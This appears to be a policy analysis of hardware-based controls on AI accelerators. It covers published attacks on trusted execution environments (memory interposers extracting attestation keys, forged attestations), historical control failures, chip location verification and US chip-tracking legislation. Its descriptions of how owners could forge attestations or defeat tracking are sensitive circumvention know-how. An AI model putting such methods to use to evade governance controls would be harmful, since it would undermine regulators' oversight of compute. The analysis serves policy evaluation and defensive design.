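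Lasers become less selective as transistors shrink. The survey reports single-bit faults on 90-nanometre chips and, with some limitations, on 45-nanometre chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or roughly a hundred per square micrometre. Infrared light that can pass through silicon is hard to focus on a spot much smaller than a square micrometre, so a pulse would disturb many transistors at once. Such a fault might still make the chip skip a licence check, but Plin's control over individual bits would be much harder to reproduce.

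### Attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in 2025 targeted the trusted execution environments in server processors, and none required a laser or opening the chip. Intel sells two versions of these environments, SGX for parts of a program and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP.

All three attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the key. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte of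 protected memory, and that version could provide only 512 megabytes.

*Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. The interposer redirected memory accesses so that two addresses led to the same physical location, which let the researchers read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the interposer could also get past a startup check for such redirection.

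*WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted the SGX key that signs attestations and only observed the traffic. The researchers could build the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They extracted the key in about 45 minutes, according to a summary of that article.

Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which the WireTap researchers and others published in October 2025, extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers. The researchers report that they again spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The *TEE.fail* researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose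 official status was fully trusted and up to date. On AMD's latest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new feature that hides encrypted data from the operator's software.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as the interposer. That is very hard for a thief in a cloud company's building to get, but an owner who wants to defeat a governance control on their own machine already has both the hardware and the operating system.

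| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 servers | Under €50 | Physical | Access to protected memory | Intel: outside its protection; a feature of newer processors helps |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 servers | Under $1,000 | Physical | Attestation key | Intel: outside its protection |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Attestation key (Intel); other signing keys (AMD) | Intel: outside its protection; AMD: no mitigation planned |

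The manufacturers do not dispute that the attacks work. In its response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to list the problem in the public register of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors, which helps against attacks that redirect memory accesses, as Battering RAM does, but not against an interposer that only reads memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published with the later attack, takes the same position and lists the affected products, from fourth-generation Xeon server processors to the Xeon 6. AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory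 Bus Interposition* (2025).

These exclusions are reasonable for cloud computing, but a regulator who relied on these products against the machine's owner would be using them outside the manufacturer's guarantee. The regulator could not expect a repair either. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026.

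### What a forged attestation allows

Suppose a regulator lets a company keep its chips running as long as each machine regularly attests that it runs approved monitoring software. With an extracted key, the company can send valid attestations from a machine that runs different software.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on Nvidia's Confidential Computing, the protected mode of its data-centre GPUs. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications without any protection, one of them an interface to a language model, while users would have seen a valid Nvidia attestation. The forged Intel attestation was enough to do this without extracting a key from the GPU or breaking into it, because the software relied on the server's processor to link the GPU to the work.

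This could defeat a built-in control without anyone touching the accelerator. A hardened security module on the accelerator's die would therefore not be enough if the regulator learned what the chip was doing only through the host computer.

The cost per machine depends on how closely the regulator checks the keys. If nobody looks for duplicates, one extracted key can sign for every machine the company owns, and $1,000 of equipment spread over 10,000 machines comes to ten cents each. A regulator who keeps a register of keys would notice one key signing for thousands of machines and could reject it, so the company would need a separate key from each server. An AI server usually holds eight accelerators, so 10,000 accelerators need 1,250 servers. At WireTap's laboratory speed of 45 minutes per key, one set of equipment could extract all the keys in 39 days of continuous work, so the cost would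 still be small.

When many chips share a secret, extracting it from one can expose the data on all of them. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million whose participants all stored the same master key in SGX. They extracted one participant's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A regulator who put one master key in every AI chip would take the same risk.

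*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a cheaper attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that uses only software, with no interposer. It recovers the root secret behind the processors' attestation keys, so a processor can prove that its firmware is up to date and still be insecure. Each processor has its own secret, but running the extraction program on another one costs almost nothing.

Operators of some affected services have responded by checking where their machines are, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in guarded buildings. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which machines they control, so others can judge how well those machines are guarded. These measures rely on a trustworthy building operator, which a government lacks when it wants to control a chip in an adversary's building.

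An operating licence that the chip checks itself, as in Petrie's off-switch, is much less exposed to the memory attacks, because a stolen attestation key would not unlock the chip. These attacks are therefore strong evidence against controls that report through a server's processor, but only weak evidence about controls that act inside the accelerator.

### From one chip to thousands of accelerators

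These experiments targeted a microcontroller and ordinary server processors, and none removed a control from an AI accelerator. Writing about systems that run language models, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that most, if not all, physical attacks demonstrated so far involve ordinary single-die chips. They consider future attacks on accelerators assembled from several smaller dies equally realistic, but this is a forecast.

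Some methods would transfer more easily than others. An H100's own memory sits beside the processor inside the same package, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections, at much greater risk to the chip. Power-supply disturbances should transfer better in principle, since every chip needs power. However, an accelerator draws hundreds of watts through many connections, and the surveyed success rates come from much smaller devices.

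A successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of finding a method for that target. The limit can be far too high, as it was for memory interposers, whose price fell from $170,000 to less than $1,000. It can also look lower than it is, because published prices usually cover only equipment. The $1,000 for TEE.fail excludes the salaries of the six researchers, who had years of experience with such attacks. A newcomer with the same tools might take much longer, at least until someone published complete instructions.

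A single success is even weaker evidence of how many chips would survive. If the true survival rate were only 5%, a laboratory would still free an accelerator at its first attempt one time in twenty. The table shows the lowest plausible survival rate, at 95% confidence, after a series of successes with no failures. The last column gives the corresponding cost of ruined chips for each working one, at $25,000 per chip.

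| Chips freed without a failure | Lowest plausible survival rate | Added cost of ruined chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $475,000 |
| 10 | 74% | $8,700 |
| 30 | 90% | $2,600 |

The calculation assumes that the laboratory reports every attempt. Researchers who want to show that an attack is possible need only one working example for a paper, so they have little reason to count the chips they broke while learning. A test of removal cost would have to count them. Running one on thirty H100s would put $750,000 of hardware at risk, which a chip manufacturer or a government could afford but most university groups could not.

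Games consoles, phones and graphics cards have carried built-in controls for years, and their owners have had good reasons to remove them. Controls in products on the market are tested on far more devices than any laboratory could test.

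## Earlier built-in controls and how long they lasted

Governments and companies have built restrictions into hardware since the 1960s, often against the wishes of the people who had the hardware. The four controls below are rough natural experiments on the cost of removal, because somebody had a reason to defeat each one.

| Control | What it restricted | Who wanted it gone | What removal was worth | How long it held | Where it failed |
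|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Encryption that US investigators could not read | Users who wanted private communications | Little, because software offered a cheap alternative | About a year from its announcement | Protocol |
| Nvidia's mining limit, 2021–2022 | Speed of cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards | Miners | Roughly $2.50 a day per card in March 2021 | Less than three weeks at first, and months after redesign | Organisation, then software |
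| Pay-television smart cards | Viewing without a subscription | Pirates who sold cloned cards | A subscription fee for every clone in use | Repeated rounds of attack and redesign | Secrets inside the card |
| Permissive action links, from the 1960s | Use of a nuclear weapon without a code | Thieves, or troops acting without orders | A working nuclear weapon | No publicly known break of the newest type | Slow installation |

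### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a cipher system that let investigators decrypt calls. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt the new system partly by agreeing to buy many of the devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

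The government announced the result, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Companies normally needed a special licence to export products with encryption, but could freely export those that used Clipper.

Each chip had its own key, and two agencies each held a share of it. At the start of a communication, the chip sent a 128-bit access field containing its serial number, the key for that session (encrypted with the chip's own key), and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Investigators who intercepted the field could use the serial number to request both shares, then rebuild the chip's key and decrypt the session key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a valid one.

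But the receiving chip did not know the sender's key, so it could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed, using a sample card from the NSA and his own computer, that a user could find a false field by trial and error. A device that sent such fields could communicate with any other Clipper device, but investigators could not recover the session key. Blaze did not have to open the chip or learn its secret cipher, which the NSA published in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

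The checksum also depended on the session key, so the user had to search again for every session. If a card could test 25 fields a second (an invented figure), a search would take about 44 minutes on average, which might be acceptable for an email but not for a phone call. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would take more than five years. The field had no spare bits, so the designers would have had to lengthen it, but that was a small change compared with the tamper-resistant casing they had already paid for.

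Replying to a draft of Blaze's paper in June 1994, the US standards agency maintained that key escrow had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while letting agencies benefit from lawful wiretaps (NIST 1994). It also pointed out that the scheme was voluntary. This defence is reasonable for typical users, since few would run a search before every message, but a user determined to avoid wiretaps could choose a different product.

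That alternative did more to end the scheme than the flaw did. Encryption in software was becoming almost free, while Clipper required special hardware, and only AT&T made a full product based on it. Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder protocol, because the hardware added cost and a central database of keys would have attracted thieves. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules. Making Clipper harder to bypass would have achieved little while users could still get other encryption. Controls on AI chips have the same problem if uncontrolled chips remain easy to buy.

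### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Miners earn cryptocurrency by running large numbers of calculations, which gaming graphics cards do well. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, February 2021) reported that miners could earn about $15 a day from a top card, the RTX 3090, and were buying cards by the pallet while gamers struggled to find any.

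Nvidia responded with a control on its next card, the RTX 3060. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* explains that the driver would detect when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also introduced processors made only for mining, which gave miners an authorised alternative. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that Nvidia told journalists the limit was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

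The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with a list price of $329 and a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining. By 16 March, the limit no longer worked on many of the cards because Nvidia had released a test driver containing internal development code that lifted it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it and it had no expiry date. It helped large operators less because it ran only on Windows and they mostly used Linux. Some other checks still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer.

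Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make a profit of about $5 a day. Halving its mining speed would have cut that roughly in half, so the leaked driver was worth about $25,000 a day to someone with 10,000 cards. The driver was free to use, and no attacker had to find a flaw or steal a key, so an estimate of removal cost based on breaking the handshake would have been irrelevant within three weeks.

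A regulator's firmware could fail in the same way. An expiring operating licence would not solve the problem if the mistaken release contained the code that checks the licence. The chip would have to reject that release, which it can do only after its version counter has advanced (see the first section). An owner can avoid the update that advances the counter by keeping the chip offline.

Later versions of the limit lasted longer. Nvidia introduced a revised version that eventually covered every card in the series except the RTX 3090. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that the mining-software company NiceHash restored 70% of full speed in August 2021 and later all of it on most models. An outside testing team confirmed the full unlock, which Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*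 dates to early May 2022. Two models launched that year had a third version, and NiceHash had restored 90% of their speed by 19 May, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

For about nine months, miners using cards with the revised limit could get only 70% of full speed. At March 2021 earnings, the missing 30% would have been worth at least $1.50 a day on a card like the RTX 3060, or about $400 over the nine months, which is more than the card's list price. The revised limit therefore reduced the card's value to miners substantially before it failed. After that, miners could download the solution, so unlocking one more card cost almost nothing.

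The limit was also harder to enforce than a lock on the whole chip. It had to detect one kind of calculation while leaving games unaffected, and mining software developers could keep changing the patterns it was built to detect. A licence check that stops all work doesn't have to distinguish between workloads.

### Pay television and repeated redesign

A pay-television decoder unscrambles channels using secrets stored on the subscriber's smart card. Pirates copied those secrets onto other cards and sold the cards. *Tamper Resistance* describes how the long conflict between these pirates and the industry did much to improve smart card security in general.

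The pirates could spread the one-off cost of reverse-engineering a card over many customers. If it cost $200,000 and a pirate sold 20,000 clones, it would add $10 to the cost of each clone, which is small compared with a year's subscription.

One defence against cloning is to put a different secret in each card. The operator can then buy a clone, identify which subscriber's card the pirate copied, and cut that card off. Pirates can respond by combining secrets from several cards. Anderson notes in *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of his book, that a pirate may buy several dozen cards for this purpose, so operators want a system that still works after the secrets in many cards have leaked. Attestation keys on AI chips raise a similar problem, since a regulator who finds a forged statement needs to know which chip's key produced it.

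Television operators can mail replacement cards to their subscribers and then change the signal so that the old cards stop working. A chip regulator has no equivalent, because a control on the die of a $25,000 accelerator stays the same until the owner buys the next generation.

Printer companies put chips in their cartridges to exclude competitors, and Anderson writes that the independent companies who break these controls are acting lawfully. They can hire engineers openly and sell the result in shops. A law against removing controls from AI chips would take away that advantage, but it would have less effect on a state that wanted to remove them.

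Anderson gives a more detailed history of the security modules that guard banks' keys. The earliest ones cut the power to the key memory when somebody opened the lid. Attackers went through the casing instead, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. A dishonest maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products sealed their core in a solid block of epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape it away.

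In the mid-1980s, IBM tried winding fine wire around the core so that cutting into it would break a circuit and erase the keys. Attackers could get past the wire by slowly eroding the epoxy around it. IBM moved on to printed membranes, which led to the 4758, the module whose hardware Anderson's group failed to break. As late as 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose the working chip of a different device with similar wire protection.

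The IBM 4758 shows that repeated redesign can produce very strong hardware. But manufacturers had been developing bank security modules since the 1970s, and they learned from attacks on models already in use. AI chips with built-in controls would have a much shorter history. If each generation lasts about two years, five rounds of redesign would take about a decade.

### Permissive action links

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. About 7,000 weapons were then with NATO commands, some guarded by very few American troops. The locks, called *permissive action links*, were meant to stop allied forces, terrorists or American officers from using a weapon without permission.

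In the newer versions, entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon. Separate mechanisms damage its essential parts if somebody tries to get past the lock, so a thief would be left with material that needs rebuilding. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers' standard was that a person with the weapon, its drawings and the technical resources of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code.

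The designers also assumed that a government behind such a theft would sacrifice several bombs to get one that worked, so the control on each bomb had to be extremely hard to defeat. If a thief had ten bombs and each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one working bomb would be 65%. To keep it below 1%, the chance of success on each attempt would have to be less than about 0.1%. A control on AI chips can be much weaker, because an attacker who wants to train a large system gains very little from one unlocked chip.

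Anderson describes tests on a control device with a self-destruct charge, which showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the explosion. The engineers therefore rewrote the software to store every key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart on the chip. Competing agencies also try to break the designs, and the off-switch and enclosure proposals for AI chips have not yet had a comparable test.

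Early permissive action links were difficult but possible to bypass, while the newest type apparently cannot be bypassed, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher, had no security clearance and worked from public documents. Experts with more direct knowledge have disagreed about how well the links would protect a stolen weapon. *Workshop on US Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (Corden, Gronlund and colleagues, 2019) reports that some participants thought people should assume a stolen weapon can be detonated, while others believed the links and arming sequences would make this difficult. No thief is publicly known to have tried.

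Installing the links took much longer than designing them. The military resented the suggestion that its officers were untrustworthy and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. It eventually accepted the locks, partly because it could station locked weapons closer to the front with less risk that the Soviet Union would capture and use them. Even so, some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no link in 1974, and in 1981 about half of those in Europe still used simple code locks.

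According to a well-known story, the Air Force kept the secret code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the story confuses permissive action links with use control systems, which are separate locks on launching the missile. If he is right, the story is not evidence that anybody defeated the links, though it would still show how an organisation can make a lock useless by choosing a code everybody can guess.

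Procedures that rely on several people can also be weaker than they look. If five people check independently and each misses one error in ten, all five should miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. Yet in 2007, five successive checks failed to stop an American aircraft from flying across the country with six live nuclear warheads that the crew thought were dummies. Staff had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Regulators who require several officials to approve each operating licence should expect those officials to be tempted to rely on one another's checks too.

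These links are a limited guide to AI chips for two reasons. First, the US government owned the weapons and wanted the locks, so armed guards and inspectors protected them from attack, whereas an AI chip would sit in the building of the person who wants its control removed. Second, Bellovin advises security engineers to find the single path that every use must take and block it there. A bomb has such a path in its arming circuits, but an accelerator moves data along many routes, and an owner needs only one that the designers overlooked.

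### What the public record leaves out

The four cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the controls that worked. Any list of famous controls will contain too many failures, because successful attacks make news and nobody hears about a lock that held against a few private attempts or that no one tried to remove.

The public record also omits some breaks. Blaze wanted to publish, and NiceHash wanted miners to use its software, so both announced their breaks. A government that had found a way into an opponent's weapons, or into export-controlled chips, would normally keep it secret. The record therefore covers hobbyists, researchers and companies better than the attackers that chip regulators worry about most. Even for known breaks, the announcement date is only the latest date on which the control can have failed, because somebody may have used the method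 privately for months beforehand.

How long a control appears to have lasted also depends on whether researchers had access to it. Blaze could examine Clipper so soon because the NSA gave him a sample and let him publish his results. Otherwise, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, and Clipper would have looked stronger than it was.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unanswered research questions, notes that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice and calls for more work before anyone relies on it for AI hardware.

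The reward for removing a control also varies widely. Lifting the mining limit was worth about $2.50 a day per card. Unlocking a $25,000 accelerator that will not run without a licence is worth about $23 a day over a three-year life, if its price reflects what the owner can earn with it, and unlocking a cluster of 10,000 is worth $250 million in total. To a state, a nuclear weapon or a military advantage from AI could be worth far more. A control that held for nine months against miners has not been tested against the effort that a larger reward would attract.

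### The comparison with copy protection

Rohlf (2024) considers hardware governance of AI an old idea that starts at a disadvantage. He finds it very similar in design, enforcement and implementation to digital rights management, the technology that restricts the copying of films, music and software. In both cases, the customer holds the device that is supposed to restrict them and can study it for as long as they like.

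Rohlf concludes that the control would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. A state could extract the firmware and look for flaws, and he expects it would also try to steal the source code or break into the engineers' computers. Software companies can fix a flaw by sending out an update, but the owner of a controlled chip may not want to install it. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that CNAS cites as a success, has largely withstood attack, but he expects attacks on export controls to be far better funded.

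The mining limit supports Rohlf's argument well, since one signed file undid the control on many cards at once. His comparison with copy protection is less convincing for laboratory attacks. Once someone has made an unprotected copy of a film, everyone else can copy it, but an unlocked accelerator provides only its own computing power, and the attacker must repeat any physical work on the next chip. The comparison is therefore a strong reason to fear class breaks, but a weaker reason to expect every control on an AI chip to fail as quickly as copy protection.

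Defenders of built-in controls can also reply that AI chips are fewer, more expensive and easier to inspect than consumer goods. The higher price makes it expensive to ruin chips while looking for a way to remove the controls, an expense that hardly mattered to television pirates. But the higher price also makes each unlocked chip more valuable, and it doesn't protect against a stolen key or a leaked driver, because attacks that use them don't ruin any chips.

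Having fewer chips makes it practical to register each one and perhaps to vary the design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting important parts into reconfigurable logic, circuits that the manufacturer can rearrange after production, where performance allows. An attacker who defeated one arrangement could then remove the controls from only a fraction of the chips. However, a product with few owners has few people testing it. Miners and journalists discovered within days that Nvidia's driver had lifted the limit. The public might never have learned this if only one government and a handful of companies had been able to try the driver.

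*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no control is invulnerable and proposes a more modest standard, that a control should make evasion meaningfully more costly and complex than it would be with no control in hardware. Nvidia's revised mining limit would meet this standard for the nine months in which it reduced miners' speed by 30%. Meeting this standard may be enough for a government that adds a control to its existing export rules, but not for one that lifts a ban because it trusts the control.

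Inspection is the advantage with the best precedent, which comes from arms control. Engineers designed tamper-resistant earthquake sensors to detect nuclear tests banned by treaty. Each sensor would sit in a steel tube buried in concrete and would itself detect most attempts to reach it. It would generate its signing key only after both sides had sealed the package, so neither side could have kept a copy. To check for hidden functions, one country could build several devices and let the other choose some to take apart. A similar arrangement could work for accelerators in declared data centres whose owners have agreed to inspections.

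## Chip tracking in current law and products

Defeating the chip tracking now in use doesn't require a laboratory. The main product, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is software that the customer installs and could delete in minutes. The leading US bill on chip tracking accepts measures that put nothing in the chip. In the removal-cost formula, the one-off cost and the per-chip cost are both close to zero, and deleting software ruins no chips. The only remaining term is exposure, because a chip that stops reporting may attract attention. Today's tracking is therefore useful only if somebody notices that a chip has stopped reporting and acts on it.

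### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning works poorly for this purpose. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them. Many researchers prefer to time a message, because no signal travels faster than light and a quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near. The check has four steps:

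1. A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key.
4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the greatest possible distance to the chip.

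For each millisecond of round-trip time, the chip can be at most 150 km from the landmark. Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia, the landmark is in Singapore, and the nearest part of southern China is about 2,000 km from the landmark. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out China. A reply after 20 milliseconds only puts it within 3,000 km, so the chip may be in China or may just have a slow connection. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also increases the calculated distance unless the landmark subtracts it. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within the distance limit of each one.

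*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that the Washington Examiner also carried, argues that attackers can only add delay. This enlarges the area where the chip could be, which looks suspicious. The argument is correct as long as the regulator calculates with the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so a regulator who assumed fibre would get tighter limits, but an owner with a faster radio link could then be up to 50% further away than the calculation allowed.

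The argument also holds only if the key is still inside the chip. An owner who had extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer beside the landmark, and that computer could respond in place of the chip, wherever the chip was. In the experiments described earlier, researchers extracted such keys from server processors but not from accelerators.

Running location checks would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the lower one assumes far fewer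 new servers. That may be realistic, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used existing Google cloud servers. At the highest estimate, the annual cost would equal the price of 500 H100s.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. The US Commerce Department has started to address rentals separately. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China.

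### When a chip stops reporting

Faking a chip's signed reply takes skill and equipment, but anyone can stop a chip from replying. It is hard for a regulator to tell when this is deliberate, because repairs, network faults and software updates also stop chips from replying.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips report every week, and 2% of them miss a report for innocent reasons. In the same week, a smuggler diverts 500 chips. The regulator sees 2,500 silent chips, of which one in five has been smuggled. If half of the silent chips that were not smuggled resume reporting each week, 125 of them are still silent after four weeks, and four in five silent chips are smuggled. Waiting gives the regulator stronger grounds for suspicion, but it also gives the smuggler a month to move the chips, which can be enough. US prosecutors allege that one scheme diverted about $510 million of servers to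 China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

Transformer writes that smuggling typically happens in transit, before anybody installs tracking software. An alert for chips that stop reporting would miss these chips, because they have never reported. To catch them, someone needs to keep a register of every chip sold and set a deadline for each chip's first report.

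How much an owner loses when a chip stops reporting also depends on who the owner is. Suppose a cloud company expects to earn $20 million from its next allocation of chips, and has a 50% chance of losing that allocation if 500 of its current chips disappear. The expected loss is $20,000 per diverted chip, about four times the cost of laboratory removal in the most favourable case above ($4,900). Tracking software that anyone can delete may therefore deter this company better than a control that takes laboratory work to remove. But Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips through shell companies or distributors in third countries, and that the shell companies then disappear. These shell companies have no next allocation to lose, and the chips keep working for their new owner.

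### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced optional tracking software for data-centre operators in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that the software could show where each chip was but could not disable it. He thought it unlikely to curb smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

The product became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes a small program, or *agent*, that the customer installs on each server. The agent sends data such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, which can also check the integrity of the firmware. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it does.

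Nvidia then began to attach conditions. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia announced a stricter condition on 30 November, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a public Senate hearing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool. The providers would use it to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia would check sites after delivery.

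Nvidia reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This coverage is still small, since developers can use that many GPUs to train a single leading system. The figure does not measure how many diverted chips the tool has found.

Protection against a dishonest operator varies by chip generation. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Without a signature from the chip, the service has to rely on the data the agent sends, which an operator who controls the server could presumably alter. Nvidia had also not explained how it would verify locations during audits or when the requirement would start.

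The main pressure on customers is commercial, since Nvidia can refuse to supply a provider that stops reporting. That threat is serious while Nvidia's chips are scarce, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Nvidia would also lose a customer each time it carried out the threat. A legal duty to report missing chips would leave less to Nvidia's discretion.

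### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a chip-tracking requirement since May 2025. The *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) proposed that every advanced AI chip carry a location check before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. It also proposed that exporters promptly report to the government any credible information they obtained about diversion or tampering.

The bill has since become more flexible. Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House's annual defence bill in June 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination. The term covers much more than built-in controls. Two of the three methods the amendment names involve no technology in the chip, and the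 "attestation" in the table is a company's assurance, not a statement signed by a chip.

| Accepted means | What it can show | How somebody might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The chips were there on the day | Show replicas, or move chips between visits |
| Periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another body the Secretary considers reliable | A trusted operator still accounts for every chip | Deceive the operator or bribe its staff |
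| Signals from a trusted landmark server | The chip's key was within a certain distance | Stop replying, or extract the key |

The Secretary could accept other methods that give "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. These might include remote video inspection, though IAPS warns that owners can fake it more easily than an in-person visit, for instance with AI-generated video.

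Inspectors can be fooled too. Prosecutors in the $510 million case allege that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive them, which would be much cheaper than editing a chip. An auditor who asked each server for a signed reply would detect plain replicas. IAPS suggests a similar combination of continuous delay checks, with inspectors following up anomalies. Audits also suit data centres with no outside connection, where a landmark cannot reach the chips.

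Huizenga's version sets no standard for tamper resistance. It does not specify a type of attacker, a minimum cost of circumvention or a required test. A program that can be deleted could therefore qualify if the Secretary judged that it made verification reliable. Burga's draft export rule, by contrast, would make a high cost of circumvention a condition of approval.

The final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This would close a gap in Cotton's bill, under which an exporter had to report only credible information and might have treated a chip's failure to respond as no information. However, the Secretary could choose to leave the requirement out.

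Someone would also have to read the reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten full-time employees to carry out an earlier version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also write the regulations, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters. Exporters would therefore do most of the follow-up, and they have less reason than the Bureau to look hard for problems with their own customers.

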